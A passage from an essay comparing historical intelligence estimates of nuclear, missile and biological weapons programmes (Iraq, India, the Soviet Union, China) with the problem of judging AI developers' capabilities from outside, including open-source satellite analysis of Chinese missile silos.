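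The electromagnetic method uses a *calutron*, a machine in which a strong magnet bends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve slightly more tightly than the rest and land in a separate collector. The Manhattan Project used calutrons, but they were slow and awkward to run on a large scale. American analysts therefore discounted them and expected Iraq to use centrifuges, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991).

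In November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. According to *Case Study*, by the official US inquiry into later errors about Iraq, they reached this judgment because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. The New York Times reports that analysts also thought a crash effort might produce one crude device in under a year.

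After the war, United Nations inspectors found a coordinated programme larger than anyone had expected. Two of them, Davis and Kay, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost between $5 billion and $10 billion. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq had built a hall for 70 electromagnetic separators and was constructing a copy of the whole plant elsewhere. Running as designed, Tarmiya could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Davis and Kay thought that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough for its first bomb.

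How close Iraq was to a bomb is less certain than the size of its programme. Only eight separators were running at Tarmiya when the war began, and Davis and Kay do not know whether Iraq could have made all 70 work. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* reports that Iraq declared it had enriched about 1.3 kilograms of uranium at its two main sites. The average enrichment was 7.2% at one site and 3% at the other, far below the 90% or so that a bomb usually needs.

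Iraq left fewer clues than the size of the effort suggests. It ordered rough iron castings for its magnets from Europe and finished them at home. No export control list covered the vacuum parts and electronics. Modern computer controls also let Iraq get more from an old method than the Americans managed in the 1940s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Tuwaitha, where Iraq developed the separators. But before the reforms that followed this discovery, the agency checked only the nuclear material Iraq had declared.

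During the Gulf War, allied analysts thought that Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. They realised how important it was when an American aircraft diverted from another mission hit the main building with a few rockets, and hundreds of Iraqis rushed to remove equipment. In May 1991, an engineer who had fled Iraq explained the site's purpose when he described a huge project to enrich uranium electromagnetically. On 28 June, Iraqi guards stopped inspectors at the gate of a military compound, but some of the inspectors climbed a water tower inside the fence and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. Iraq declared its enrichment work soon afterwards.

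Something similar could happen in AI if analysts keep looking for signs of the last important advance. If they expect dangerous capabilities to come from a single enormous training run, they may overlook a developer that reaches them by giving an existing model extra training in a narrow field or by running many copies together. A method that failed five years ago may also work on today's chips, much as calutrons improved with modern electronics. The China case suggests that before moving an estimate later because one route is going slowly, an analyst should ask what else would explain the evidence that doesn't fit.

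### A decision that left few traces

India already had reactors, plutonium and skilled scientists by the early 1970s, so a test depended mostly on whether its government wanted one. In August 1972, American analysts estimated that India could produce a device "within a few days to a year" of deciding to, and put the chance that it had already decided at "roughly even". Their estimate was nearly right. According to one historian's reconstruction in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), work on the main components had begun that spring, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations in September. India's explosion of the device on 18 May 1974 still surprised the United States.

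The Intelligence Community Staff's official post-mortem, *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), criticised "waffling judgments" and said that the evidence in 1972 had justified odds of 60 to 40 in favour of a decision to test. Stating those odds probably wouldn't have changed much. The failures after the estimate were more damaging. The post-mortem found that analysts produced less and less about India's programme in the 20 months before the explosion. Nobody asked photo interpreters to study satellite pictures that analysts had specially requested. The agencies also paid more attention to what India could do than to what it intended.

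American officials had leads about India's nuclear test. In June 1972 a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the State Department that India had decided to test and would do so in the Thar Desert. He was right, but American officials discounted what he said because it was not the official view of the Japanese foreign ministry. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission's representative in India became suspicious when the head of India's main nuclear research centre refused access for an experiment that India had already approved. Yet five months before the test, the American embassy reported that an early test was less likely than in previous years.

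India was a low priority for the Nixon administration, which was occupied with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union. State Department analysts warned in January 1972 that an Indian attempt to hide nuclear test preparations "may well succeed" because so little effort was going into collecting information.

India surprised the United States again when it tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998. American agencies had detected preparations at the Pokhran test site in late 1995, and many observers believe that American protests persuaded India to stop. But Best (1998) points out in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* that the protests may also have shown India what American satellites could see. In 1998 a small circle of officials planned the tests and took care to avoid work that satellites would easily notice. Analysts were checking the site regularly but not constantly.

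The party that led India's new government had promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Indian leaders then assured American officials that they would do nothing hasty and were reviewing their whole security policy. Many analysts were more inclined to believe the assurances than the manifesto, because they thought testing was against India's interests. Best considers this habit of discounting apparently irrational policies harder to correct than the organisation of the agencies. The CIA's director conceded in the *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998) that the agencies "did not get it right". Richelson, in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, calls the explanations offered after the two surprises "strikingly similar".

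Of these causes, this one probably applies most directly to AI. A developer with a capable model and plenty of chips can train the model to break into networks, or use it for AI research, without building anything new. A few people can make that decision, and the extra training may take only days. Outsiders may dismiss a company's stated intention to automate research as marketing, much as observers dismissed the Indian manifesto. Watching only the most famous companies would repeat the mistake of the early 1970s, when American attention was elsewhere. If outsiders publish exactly how they detected a secret training run, the next one may be harder to detect.

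### Weapons work in ordinary laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975 (*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*). The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and medicines.

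Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme well before they knew its size. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By 1984 the US government was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Reliable information about the programme's scale came mainly from two insiders who later defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat itself, defected to the United States in 1992. *Nuclear blindness* reports that after Alibek's defection the American and British governments were sure enough to challenge Russia openly about the programme as late as 1993.

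*The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* gives figures of two tons of anthrax a day in 1987 for a single plant under Alibek and 5,000 tons a year for the whole country. These figures seem to rest heavily on Alibek's account, and they may describe what the plants could have made in a war rather than what they did make. Part of the Soviet plan was to keep seed cultures, small stocks of live germs from which factories could grow large quantities when ordered. A weapons programme can therefore consist of a freezer of seed cultures and a pharmaceutical factory, which is an extreme form of latency.

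Even senior defectors could not answer everything, because people in a secret organisation usually know their own part well and the other parts only by rumour. *Nuclear blindness* lists questions that remained open at the end of the 1990s, including what had happened in Ministry of Defence laboratories that Western experts had never been able to visit, and where the plans for production and deployment had gone.

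Biological weapons research may be the closest historical parallel to AI research. Both have innocent uses and need not end in anything as conspicuous as a nuclear test, so photographs of a site or a list of its purchases may reveal little about its purpose. Their products are also easy to multiply, since a factory can grow tons of bacteria from a small culture and a developer can copy a file of weights. The most useful evidence about either may be what employees know.

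The comparison with biological weapons works less well for the largest training runs, which need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, whereas a biological laboratory can fit inside an ordinary institute. Most leading developers also sell their models, so outsiders can test at least some of what they make. Their employees can change jobs and talk to journalists at far less risk than a Soviet scientist would have faced. A small team that starts with a stolen or freely available model is closer to the biological case. It can train the model further with far fewer chips than the original developer needed, and its office need not look unusual.

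AI is harder to judge in one respect. A biological weapons programme needs people to prepare the agent for use as a weapon and fill bombs or warheads with it, and those people know that they aren't making medicine. An AI developer may produce a dangerous model without meaning to, and until someone tests it for the dangerous ability, there may be no insider with anything to report. Delay also matters more with AI. Pasechnik defected more than 14 years after the convention took effect, and what he knew was still urgent, but an equally late account of an AI developer would mostly be of historical interest.

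### Whether only the date was missed

Defenders of the agencies reply that these cases make the record look worse than it was. They distinguish *strategic warning*, which is notice of a developing danger early enough for a government to prepare, from *tactical warning*, which is notice of when and where something will happen. They argue that the agencies often gave strategic warning and missed only the date.

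By the end of 1993, American intelligence agencies thought it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two nuclear bombs. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, announced on 3 October 2006 that it would carry out a nuclear test, and did so six days later. The agencies failed to foresee some of its later tests, but by then no government could have doubted that it had a nuclear programme. But American intelligence missed the early construction of a North Korean-designed reactor in Syria, as Sokolski (2018) acknowledges in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*.

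Sokolski's project reviewed eight cases with former officials and concluded that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely why governments failed to act against proliferation. Washington had considerable evidence about Israel, for instance, but cared more about other things. It did respond to early warnings about South Korea and Taiwan, and both gave up their weapons projects. Sokolski also says American intelligence understood Pakistan's progress well, which is hard to reconcile with Bollfrass's finding that it underestimated Pakistan. The two may be judging different years or answering different questions.

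The Chinese test of 1964 also partly supports the defence. US officials had expected a Chinese bomb for years. On 29 September, 17 days before the test, Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that one might occur soon, to soften its effect on world opinion. Yet the formal estimate was still that the test would probably come after 1964. The Soviet ambassador had told the Americans in September that China could test at almost any time, and a State Department specialist on China was confident that a test was near. CIA analysts replied that the evidence suggested otherwise unless China had an undiscovered reactor. Rusk could give his warning because officials had prepared for an outcome that the agencies thought unlikely.

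The defence that an estimate was only slightly wrong can excuse too much. In October 1949 Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that the estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb had been wrong by only "a few months". This was roughly true of mid-1950, the earliest date the CIA had thought possible, but the date it had called most probable was wrong by almost four years. The defence also does not apply to Iraq before 1991, where analysts missed the main enrichment method and most of the nuclear programme, or to the Soviet biological weapons programme, whose scale they learned from defectors.

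Strategic warning about AI is already easy to get, because developers publish the capabilities they are worried about and anyone can see that their models are improving. Governments mostly lack tactical warning, and they have much less time to make up for the lack. Nearly 13 years passed between the 1993 judgment about North Korea and the country's first nuclear test, while OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. A government that wanted to secure hospitals or power grids before the release would have had to start on strategic warning alone, as Rusk did, without waiting for a firm date.

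## Why other weapons programmes were overestimated

Many of the CIA analysts who expected the first Soviet bomb four years later than it came had worked in the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. During the war, that section had overestimated how close Germany was to a bomb.

### Fear in place of evidence

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and American scientists feared that Germany was ahead in the race for a bomb. But German scientists were still doing basic research in the spring of 1945.

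The Americans had little direct evidence about a German bomb project and chose the most alarming interpretation of most of it. Jackson and colleagues recount that the Americans took the lack of evidence as a sign of good German security. When German scientists published on subjects that the United States censored, the Americans suspected the Nazis of pretending to be careless. British codebreakers had read thousands of German messages without finding compelling evidence of a bomb project, but the Americans gave this little weight because they had no direct access to the source. They accepted that they had overestimated the project only in November 1944, when a team following the Allied armies found documents in Strasbourg that showed it.

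Overestimating the German programme was understandable, because the United States already intended to destroy the Nazi regime. A false alarm therefore did little extra harm to the war effort, while missing a real German bomb could have been catastrophic. But fear of a German bomb was also the main reason the United States started building its own, and the project continued at full speed after the Strasbourg documents had removed that reason.

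### What factories could make

The next large overestimates were of Soviet bombers and missiles. From 1955 to 1957 American agencies forecast 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never had more than about 150, plus 50 that it used as tankers. Garthoff explains in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the agencies had corrected this error by 1958, using photographs from U-2 spy planes and a closer study of Soviet aircraft factories. By then they had made a worse error about Soviet missiles.

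An *intercontinental ballistic missile* (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead between continents in about half an hour. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. American agencies had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was close to right. But they panicked after Sputnik, and that December forecast 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the *missile gap*.

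Later forecasts were lower but still far too high. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reproduce a CIA history that compares the forecast of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Most agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
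| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Analysts had watched Soviet test flights but had found no launch site outside the test range, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make. The low forecasts matched the output of one plant, and the high forecasts matched the output of two. But Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of their first ICBM, which was huge and awkward to use, and wait for a better one.

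Some of the evidence fitted both views. Soviet engineers stopped testing the missile for a long time in 1958 and 1959. CIA, Army and Navy analysts took this as a sign of technical trouble, while the Air Force thought the missile was finished and the Soviet Union was already deploying it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the second view by announcing in February 1959 that mass production had begun. A CIA paper that June treated his claim as fact.

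Other evidence pointed more clearly to a small programme. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range and classed four others as possible. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need as many as 500,000 construction workers, whose activity should have been easy to spot. Air Force officers replied that the United States was looking in the wrong places. That claim was hard to refute, because the U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

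Satellites could cover much more ground. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Analysts also learned from the test range what a launch site should look like. By September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain launch sites. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. Three months earlier, analysts had estimated 50 to 100. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The Air Force still insisted that there were about 50 launchers. The agencies now forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the true figure was 91.

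Forecasts then became too low. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the common belief that the United States always exaggerated Soviet forces. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, he checked 51 forecasts that American defence secretaries had made after the missile gap. In 42 of them, the Soviet Union went on to deploy more weapons than even the highest figure. Garthoff found the same pattern in the agencies' secret estimates of ICBMs:

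| Date of estimate | Forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

By this time analysts could count existing launchers accurately from photographs, and their short-term forecasts were good. But photographs could not show how many missiles the Soviet Union would want years later. Their longer-term forecasts were wrong because they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack and would not try to match the United States.

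### Silence as a sign of hiding

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

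The most important physical evidence for a nuclear programme was high-strength aluminium tubes, which Iraq had tried to buy by the tens of thousands. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders inside uranium centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which oversees America's nuclear weapons laboratories, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and closely matched the tubes Iraq already used in artillery rockets. The specialists were right about the tubes, but even their department agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

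The CIA gave too much weight to the possibility that the aluminium tubes Iraq ordered could be made into centrifuges. It should have asked which explanation fitted the tubes best. They were exactly what Iraq would have ordered for rockets, and it would probably have ordered different tubes for centrifuges.

The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that the reports available to analysts did not support most of the estimate's main judgments. In 2005 the presidential commission cited above found that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. In effect, analysts had demanded proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. They knew Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so they read its denials and the lack of evidence as signs of further deception.

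Simple arithmetic shows what is wrong with this. Suppose an analyst thinks a country is as likely as not to have a secret programme. If there is a programme, the country hides it so well that a search finds nothing 90 percent of the time. If there is none, the search finds nothing 95 percent of the time and a false lead in the rest. After an unsuccessful search, the probability of a programme is

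(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 49 percent.

Failing to find a weapons programme can't make it more likely that one exists, even when a country is good at hiding things and the search tells analysts almost nothing. Analysts need other evidence to justify becoming more worried. They had some in Iraq's case, because the government had obstructed inspectors for years. But the government also had other reasons to be evasive. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons.

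### Equipment without skill

A country can have a real weapons programme and still be much further from a weapon than its equipment suggests. The political scientist Jacques Hymans found in 2012 that all seven countries that had started dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 had succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later had succeeded, and they took about 17 years.

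Hymans blames bad management. In many of the later projects, authoritarian leaders interfered with the scientists, set impossible deadlines and rewarded loyalty over competence. Outsiders saw the money and equipment and assumed the projects were well run. Bad management is probably only part of the explanation, because the later projects also faced tighter export controls and many of the countries were poorer.

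In biology, analysts can also overlook a programme's lack of *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. In 2002 American researchers made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, and some observers feared that anyone could now follow the published method. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats, found that one step, preparing an extract from human cells, depended on tacit knowledge because written instructions were not enough to make the extract work reliably. Vogel argues in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that American assessments of biological weapons concentrate on materials and equipment and neglect the people who have to use them.

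Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that skill belongs to teams as well as individuals, and that secrecy makes it harder for a team to learn. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, its own laboratories and university-trained scientists. It sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain, so nobody fell ill. That failure would have been a poor reason to dismiss the cult, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent.

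### Whether each error produces its opposite

Iraq seems to show analysts overcorrecting. They missed most of its nuclear programme before 1991, then in 2002 they saw one that no longer existed. Some people draw a general rule from cases like this, and their argument has four premises:

1. A conspicuous error embarrasses an intelligence agency.
2. Its analysts respond by changing their assumptions, because they can't quickly get better evidence.
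3. The evidence about the next case is so thin that the assumptions largely decide the estimate.
4. The new assumptions are further from the truth than the situation warrants, in the opposite direction.

Iraq fits all four quite well. The presidential commission thought the discoveries of 1991 had made analysts reluctant to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt. Analysts had little fresh evidence after UN inspectors left in 1998. And Iraq had given up its weapons while analysts were becoming more suspicious.

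The missile gap is harder to explain as an overcorrection. Forecasts of the first Soviet ICBMs were about right before 1957, so analysts had no earlier mistake about missiles to make up for. They overestimated Soviet missile numbers because Sputnik frightened them.

The low forecasts of the 1960s look more like overcorrection, but the timing doesn't fit well because the agencies' forecasts stayed slightly too high for about another year after the missile gap closed in 1961. The agencies also had a good reason to lower them. In an October 1963 estimate published by the State Department, analysts reported that the Soviet Union had interrupted its ICBM deployment in the summer and autumn of 1962.

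While the agencies overestimated the Soviet missiles that could reach the United States, they underestimated the shorter-range ones aimed mainly at Europe. In 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to stop at about 250 launchers for the shorter-range missiles, but it eventually had 709. Garthoff attributes this to American analysts caring most about weapons that could hit America and assuming that Soviet planners had the same priorities. British analysts, who worked from much the same raw intelligence, were more accurate about ICBMs but also did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

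There is better evidence of overcorrection in the 1970s. Garthoff reports that the low forecasts of the 1960s made American officials more worried about Soviet missiles. In 1976 the CIA's director let a group of outside critics, called Team B, write a rival estimate. Team B forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B even treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of detecting submarines as ominous. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) mentions other projections from the period, which put the number of Soviet ICBM warheads as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. In 1990 the Soviet Union had 10,700 long-range nuclear warheads of all kinds. Overcorrection was not the only cause, since several of Team B's backers already opposed arms control and wanted a harder policy. Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and a critic of Team B,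 thinks it had little direct effect on the official estimates.

Analysts can also correct an error without making the opposite one. The estimates that Miller scored contained far fewer false alarms from 1960 on, yet analysts caught about the same share of real cases. Sometimes analysts repeat an error instead. India surprised them in 1974 and again in 1998. Overcorrection is a danger, but analysts can't predict the direction of their next error from the last one.

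### Who gains from a high estimate

Analysts often overestimated Soviet forces because they thought it was safer to buy too many weapons than to risk defeat in a war. Garthoff objects that analysts almost never considered how the Soviet Union might react. If the United States built more missiles because of an exaggerated threat, the Soviet Union could build more too.

A government can act cautiously without its analysts exaggerating the threat. Suppose missing a real threat would do 20 times as much harm as preparing for one that does not exist. Preparation is then worthwhile once the probability of the threat exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. An analyst who puts the probability at 5 percent should still report 5 percent. If the analyst raises the figure to be safe and the government then adds its own margin, the government will count the same caution twice.

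Military budgets also mattered. The Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a large Soviet missile threat, gave the highest estimates. In December 1960 it forecast up to 1,200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1965, when the actual number was 209. The Army and Navy gave the lowest and most accurate estimates. Self-interest may partly explain their accuracy, because they competed with the Air Force for funding. But the State Department, which had no missiles to buy, gave forecasts nearly as high as the Air Force's.

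Politicians can influence estimates too. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) defines politicisation as manipulating estimates to reflect policy preferences. A leader may threaten or reward analysts directly, or just let them know which answer would be welcome. Rovner argues that leaders do this mostly when they have committed to a controversial policy and need public support, because people assume intelligence agencies know things others don't.

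This pressure can also push estimates down. During the Vietnam War, President Johnson's administration wanted to hear that it was wearing down the enemy, and military intelligence persistently underestimated the number of communist guerrillas. One CIA analyst found captured documents indicating that a province had ten times as many guerrillas as the official figure. Senior officials shelved the analyst's memo.

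The economist Oliver Latham tested whether such cases were part of a pattern. In *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, he compared about 300 American estimates of Soviet bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles with figures compiled after the Cold War. He scored how hawkish each president was in two ways, using the positions presidents took on votes in Congress and the words they had used in speeches about defence before they received secret intelligence. Estimates were higher under more hawkish presidents, by 60 weapons of each kind for every standard deviation in hawkishness, which is roughly a typical difference between presidents. The effect was larger for forecasts than for estimates of current forces, as one would expect if analysts feel freer to please a president when nobody can check their answer soon.

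However, the sample covers only seven presidents, so one unusual presidency can have a large effect on the result. Eisenhower's had by far the largest average overestimate. When Latham measured errors as percentages of the true number, the link with the speech-based score was no longer statistically significant. Periods of high tension might also have produced both hawkish presidents and frightened analysts, although the main result held when Latham tried to account for this.

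Political pressure also did not stop the agencies from correcting their estimate in 1961. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, but eight months into his presidency the agencies, which by then had photographs, told him it did not exist. Iraq is harder to interpret. The presidential commission found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments, but it accepted that the atmosphere before the war had discouraged doubt. Latham notes that reports written only for the president were even more alarmist than those that circulated more widely. This counts against the idea that the agencies exaggerated only to persuade the public, though they may still have been telling the president what he expected to hear.

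### Which of these errors could recur with AI

The missile gap is probably the most useful warning for people who estimate AI capabilities from computing hardware. An analyst can calculate what a developer could train with its chips, much as the CIA calculated what Soviet factories could build. But the developer may be using those chips to serve customers, or its latest training run may have failed. Mistaking four missiles for 200 has no equivalent in AI, because models can be copied, but an analyst could still easily be wrong about whether a model exists.

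Fear and silence could lead outsiders to overestimate withheld models and secret state projects. A developer that stops publishing research or delays a release may be hiding a breakthrough, but it may also be in trouble, as Soviet missile engineers were in 1958. Exaggerated claims about a released model should not last as long, because thousands of people can try it.

A lack of skill or good management should matter most for developers starting from scratch, who can waste a great deal of hardware. It is little obstacle to someone who steals or downloads a finished model, because the weights already contain much of the skill that went into training it. A lack of tacit knowledge still limits what people can do with a model's help. Even if a model gives excellent written advice about growing a virus, a novice may not be able to follow it in a laboratory.

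Governments have the same incentives to overestimate AI rivals as they had with earlier weapons programmes. An agency that wants a larger AI budget benefits when a rival looks frightening, and so does a politician who has promised to win a race against that rival. Safety researchers may also lean towards the worst case because they think it prudent. Analysts may also overcorrect after a surprise. Someone surprised by DeepSeek in January 2025 might now assume that every Chinese developer has a secret stock of chips. Some developers may have one, but the surprise about DeepSeek is not evidence about the others.

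## What open-source analysts found and missed in nuclear programmes

Governments made most of the estimates described so far, using spies, intercepted messages and secret satellites. Open-source analysts have none of these, yet diplomats and journalists rely on their counts of the world's nuclear weapons. Most people who try to judge AI developers from outside also lack secret sources.

### How the analysts work

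*A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025) demonstrates the method on the CFR-600, a Chinese reactor design that produces more plutonium than it consumes. Before studying a picture, the analyst works out what such a reactor should look like: a concrete building 40 to 50 metres long, probably with a domed roof, and a tall stack beside it. Liquid sodium cools the reactor, so it also needs argon, a gas that keeps the sodium away from air and water. Krawec found a domed building, four thin towers that could handle argon, and water flowing out into the sea, and concluded that at least one reactor was probably running. A sodium-cooled reactor can run without giving off a visible plume, but an analyst who knew only ordinary reactors might have seen no steam and thought it was idle.

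Choosing where to look is often hard because detailed satellite images are expensive and cover small areas. Analysts first scan free or cheap, less detailed images for signs of construction, then buy detailed images of the places that look interesting. Sometimes they can also rule places out. Tearline's *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* excluded terrain where China could not build missile silos quickly, and listed eight sites that met its criteria.

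Analysts check what they see against trade records, scientific papers, company announcements and photographs taken on the ground. Customs data on parts that North Korea imported in the early 2000s, for example, helped them work out which type of centrifuge it uses. They then publish their images and reasoning so others can find mistakes.

### Silos in the desert

In 2020 the US Defense Department thought China had about 100 intercontinental missiles. A year later, open-source analysts found that it was building room for 320 more.

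According to *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026), the search for China's new missile silos began when Hans Kristensen, Korda's colleague at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), used a Chinese state media video of a military exercise to locate a previously unknown missile training area. China was building silos there under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter. The domes hid the work from satellites but gave analysts a distinctive shape to look for.

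Decker Eveleth, then a college student, found about 120 of these shelters near Yumen, in north-western China. They stood about 3 kilometres apart across 700 square miles. A detailed satellite image covers only about 30 square miles, so photographing the whole field would have taken at least 23 images. Lewis and Eveleth instead relied on coarser images, which the company Planet takes almost daily over wide areas (*Chinese ICBM Silos*, 2021). The discovery became public on 30 June 2021. FAS announced a second field near Hami on 26 July, and a US Air Force research institute disclosed a third on 12 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. Lee identified the third from free European images in *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*.

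This success shows that open-source analysts can find unknown sites under good conditions. They knew what they were looking for, and there were more than a hundred examples of it in open desert. Even so, they didn't find the Yumen field until 15 months after construction began, though most of the building had happened in the last few months. Schneider (2024) notes that private groups reported the silos before the Pentagon confirmed them, but American intelligence may already have known about them, since agencies often keep such discoveries secret.

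Analysts also could not tell from the number of silos how many missiles China would put in them. In the late 1970s the United States had planned to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter. At that ratio, 120 silos would hold about five missiles. Jeffrey Lewis thought China was probably planning something similar, while Eveleth was neutral. Radar can penetrate some materials, but it did not help much. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* reports that a radar image of one dome clearly showed the frame of its airlock but little of what was underneath. Asia Times has since put the number of missiles in the three fields at roughly 100, or about one for every three silos. China may be leaving some silos empty on purpose, or it may not have finished filling them. Analysts who map AI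 data centres from satellite images have a similar problem, because they can measure a building without knowing how many chips are in it.

### Three thousand warheads in tunnels

Ten years before the silo discoveries, students at Georgetown University suggested that China might have up to 3,000 nuclear warheads. The usual estimate at the time was roughly 250, according to AFP's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force* (2011). The students' 363-page study, supervised by the former Pentagon official Phillip Karber, examined the tunnels where China stores missiles.

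The tunnels were real, but a tunnel's length says very little about how many warheads are inside. Kristensen, in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, started from the material China would have needed:

| Material | Needed for 3,000 warheads | China's estimated military stock |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 9–12 tons | 1.8 tons |
| Highly enriched uranium | 45–75 tons | 16 tons |

The plutonium was enough for 450 to 600 warheads, and Kristensen thought China had about 240. The study was also wrong about at least one satellite image. It labelled a valley near Kunming a missile base, but the roads and tunnel entrances there were too narrow for the missile launchers.

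Lewis and Gregory Kulacki, another specialist on China's nuclear forces, traced the source of the high numbers, as Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011) describes. Karber had cited Chinese blog posts, which drew on an anonymous message in a 1990s internet discussion group. The person who posted it had read only another user's summary of an article in a Hong Kong magazine. Kulacki went to Hong Kong and found the article. It seems to have copied its figures from a 1986 article by an American, so the apparently Chinese evidence was probably an old American estimate.

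In *Prof. Karber Adjusts His Report on China's Nuclear Arsenal*, Kulacki (2011) reports that Karber then replaced a graph of China's possible arsenal with one of yearly warhead production. Lewis objected that the new figures came from the same unreliable source. Other people could find the error because the evidence had been published, but newspapers around the world had already repeated the claim.

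Later official figures are also evidence against the students' estimate. Even after the silo discoveries, the Pentagon expected China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030, a third of what the students had suggested for 2011.

A limit based on materials is only as reliable as the estimate of those materials. The CIA used similar reasoning about Soviet uranium in the 1940s and was badly wrong. Kristensen's case was stronger because several separate estimates of China's plutonium roughly agreed, and 3,000 warheads would have needed at least five times as much. Similar arithmetic can rule out a claim that an AI developer trained a huge model on a few chips, but it can't rule out that the developer stole one.

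Kristensen was less successful at forecasting. He took a 2009 judgment by American intelligence to mean that no vast expansion of China's arsenal was in sight. This may have been a fair reading of China's plans at the time, but ten years later China had new silos, which he was helping to count.

### A reactor without the usual signs

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. It housed a nearly finished nuclear reactor, which open-source analysts had not found.

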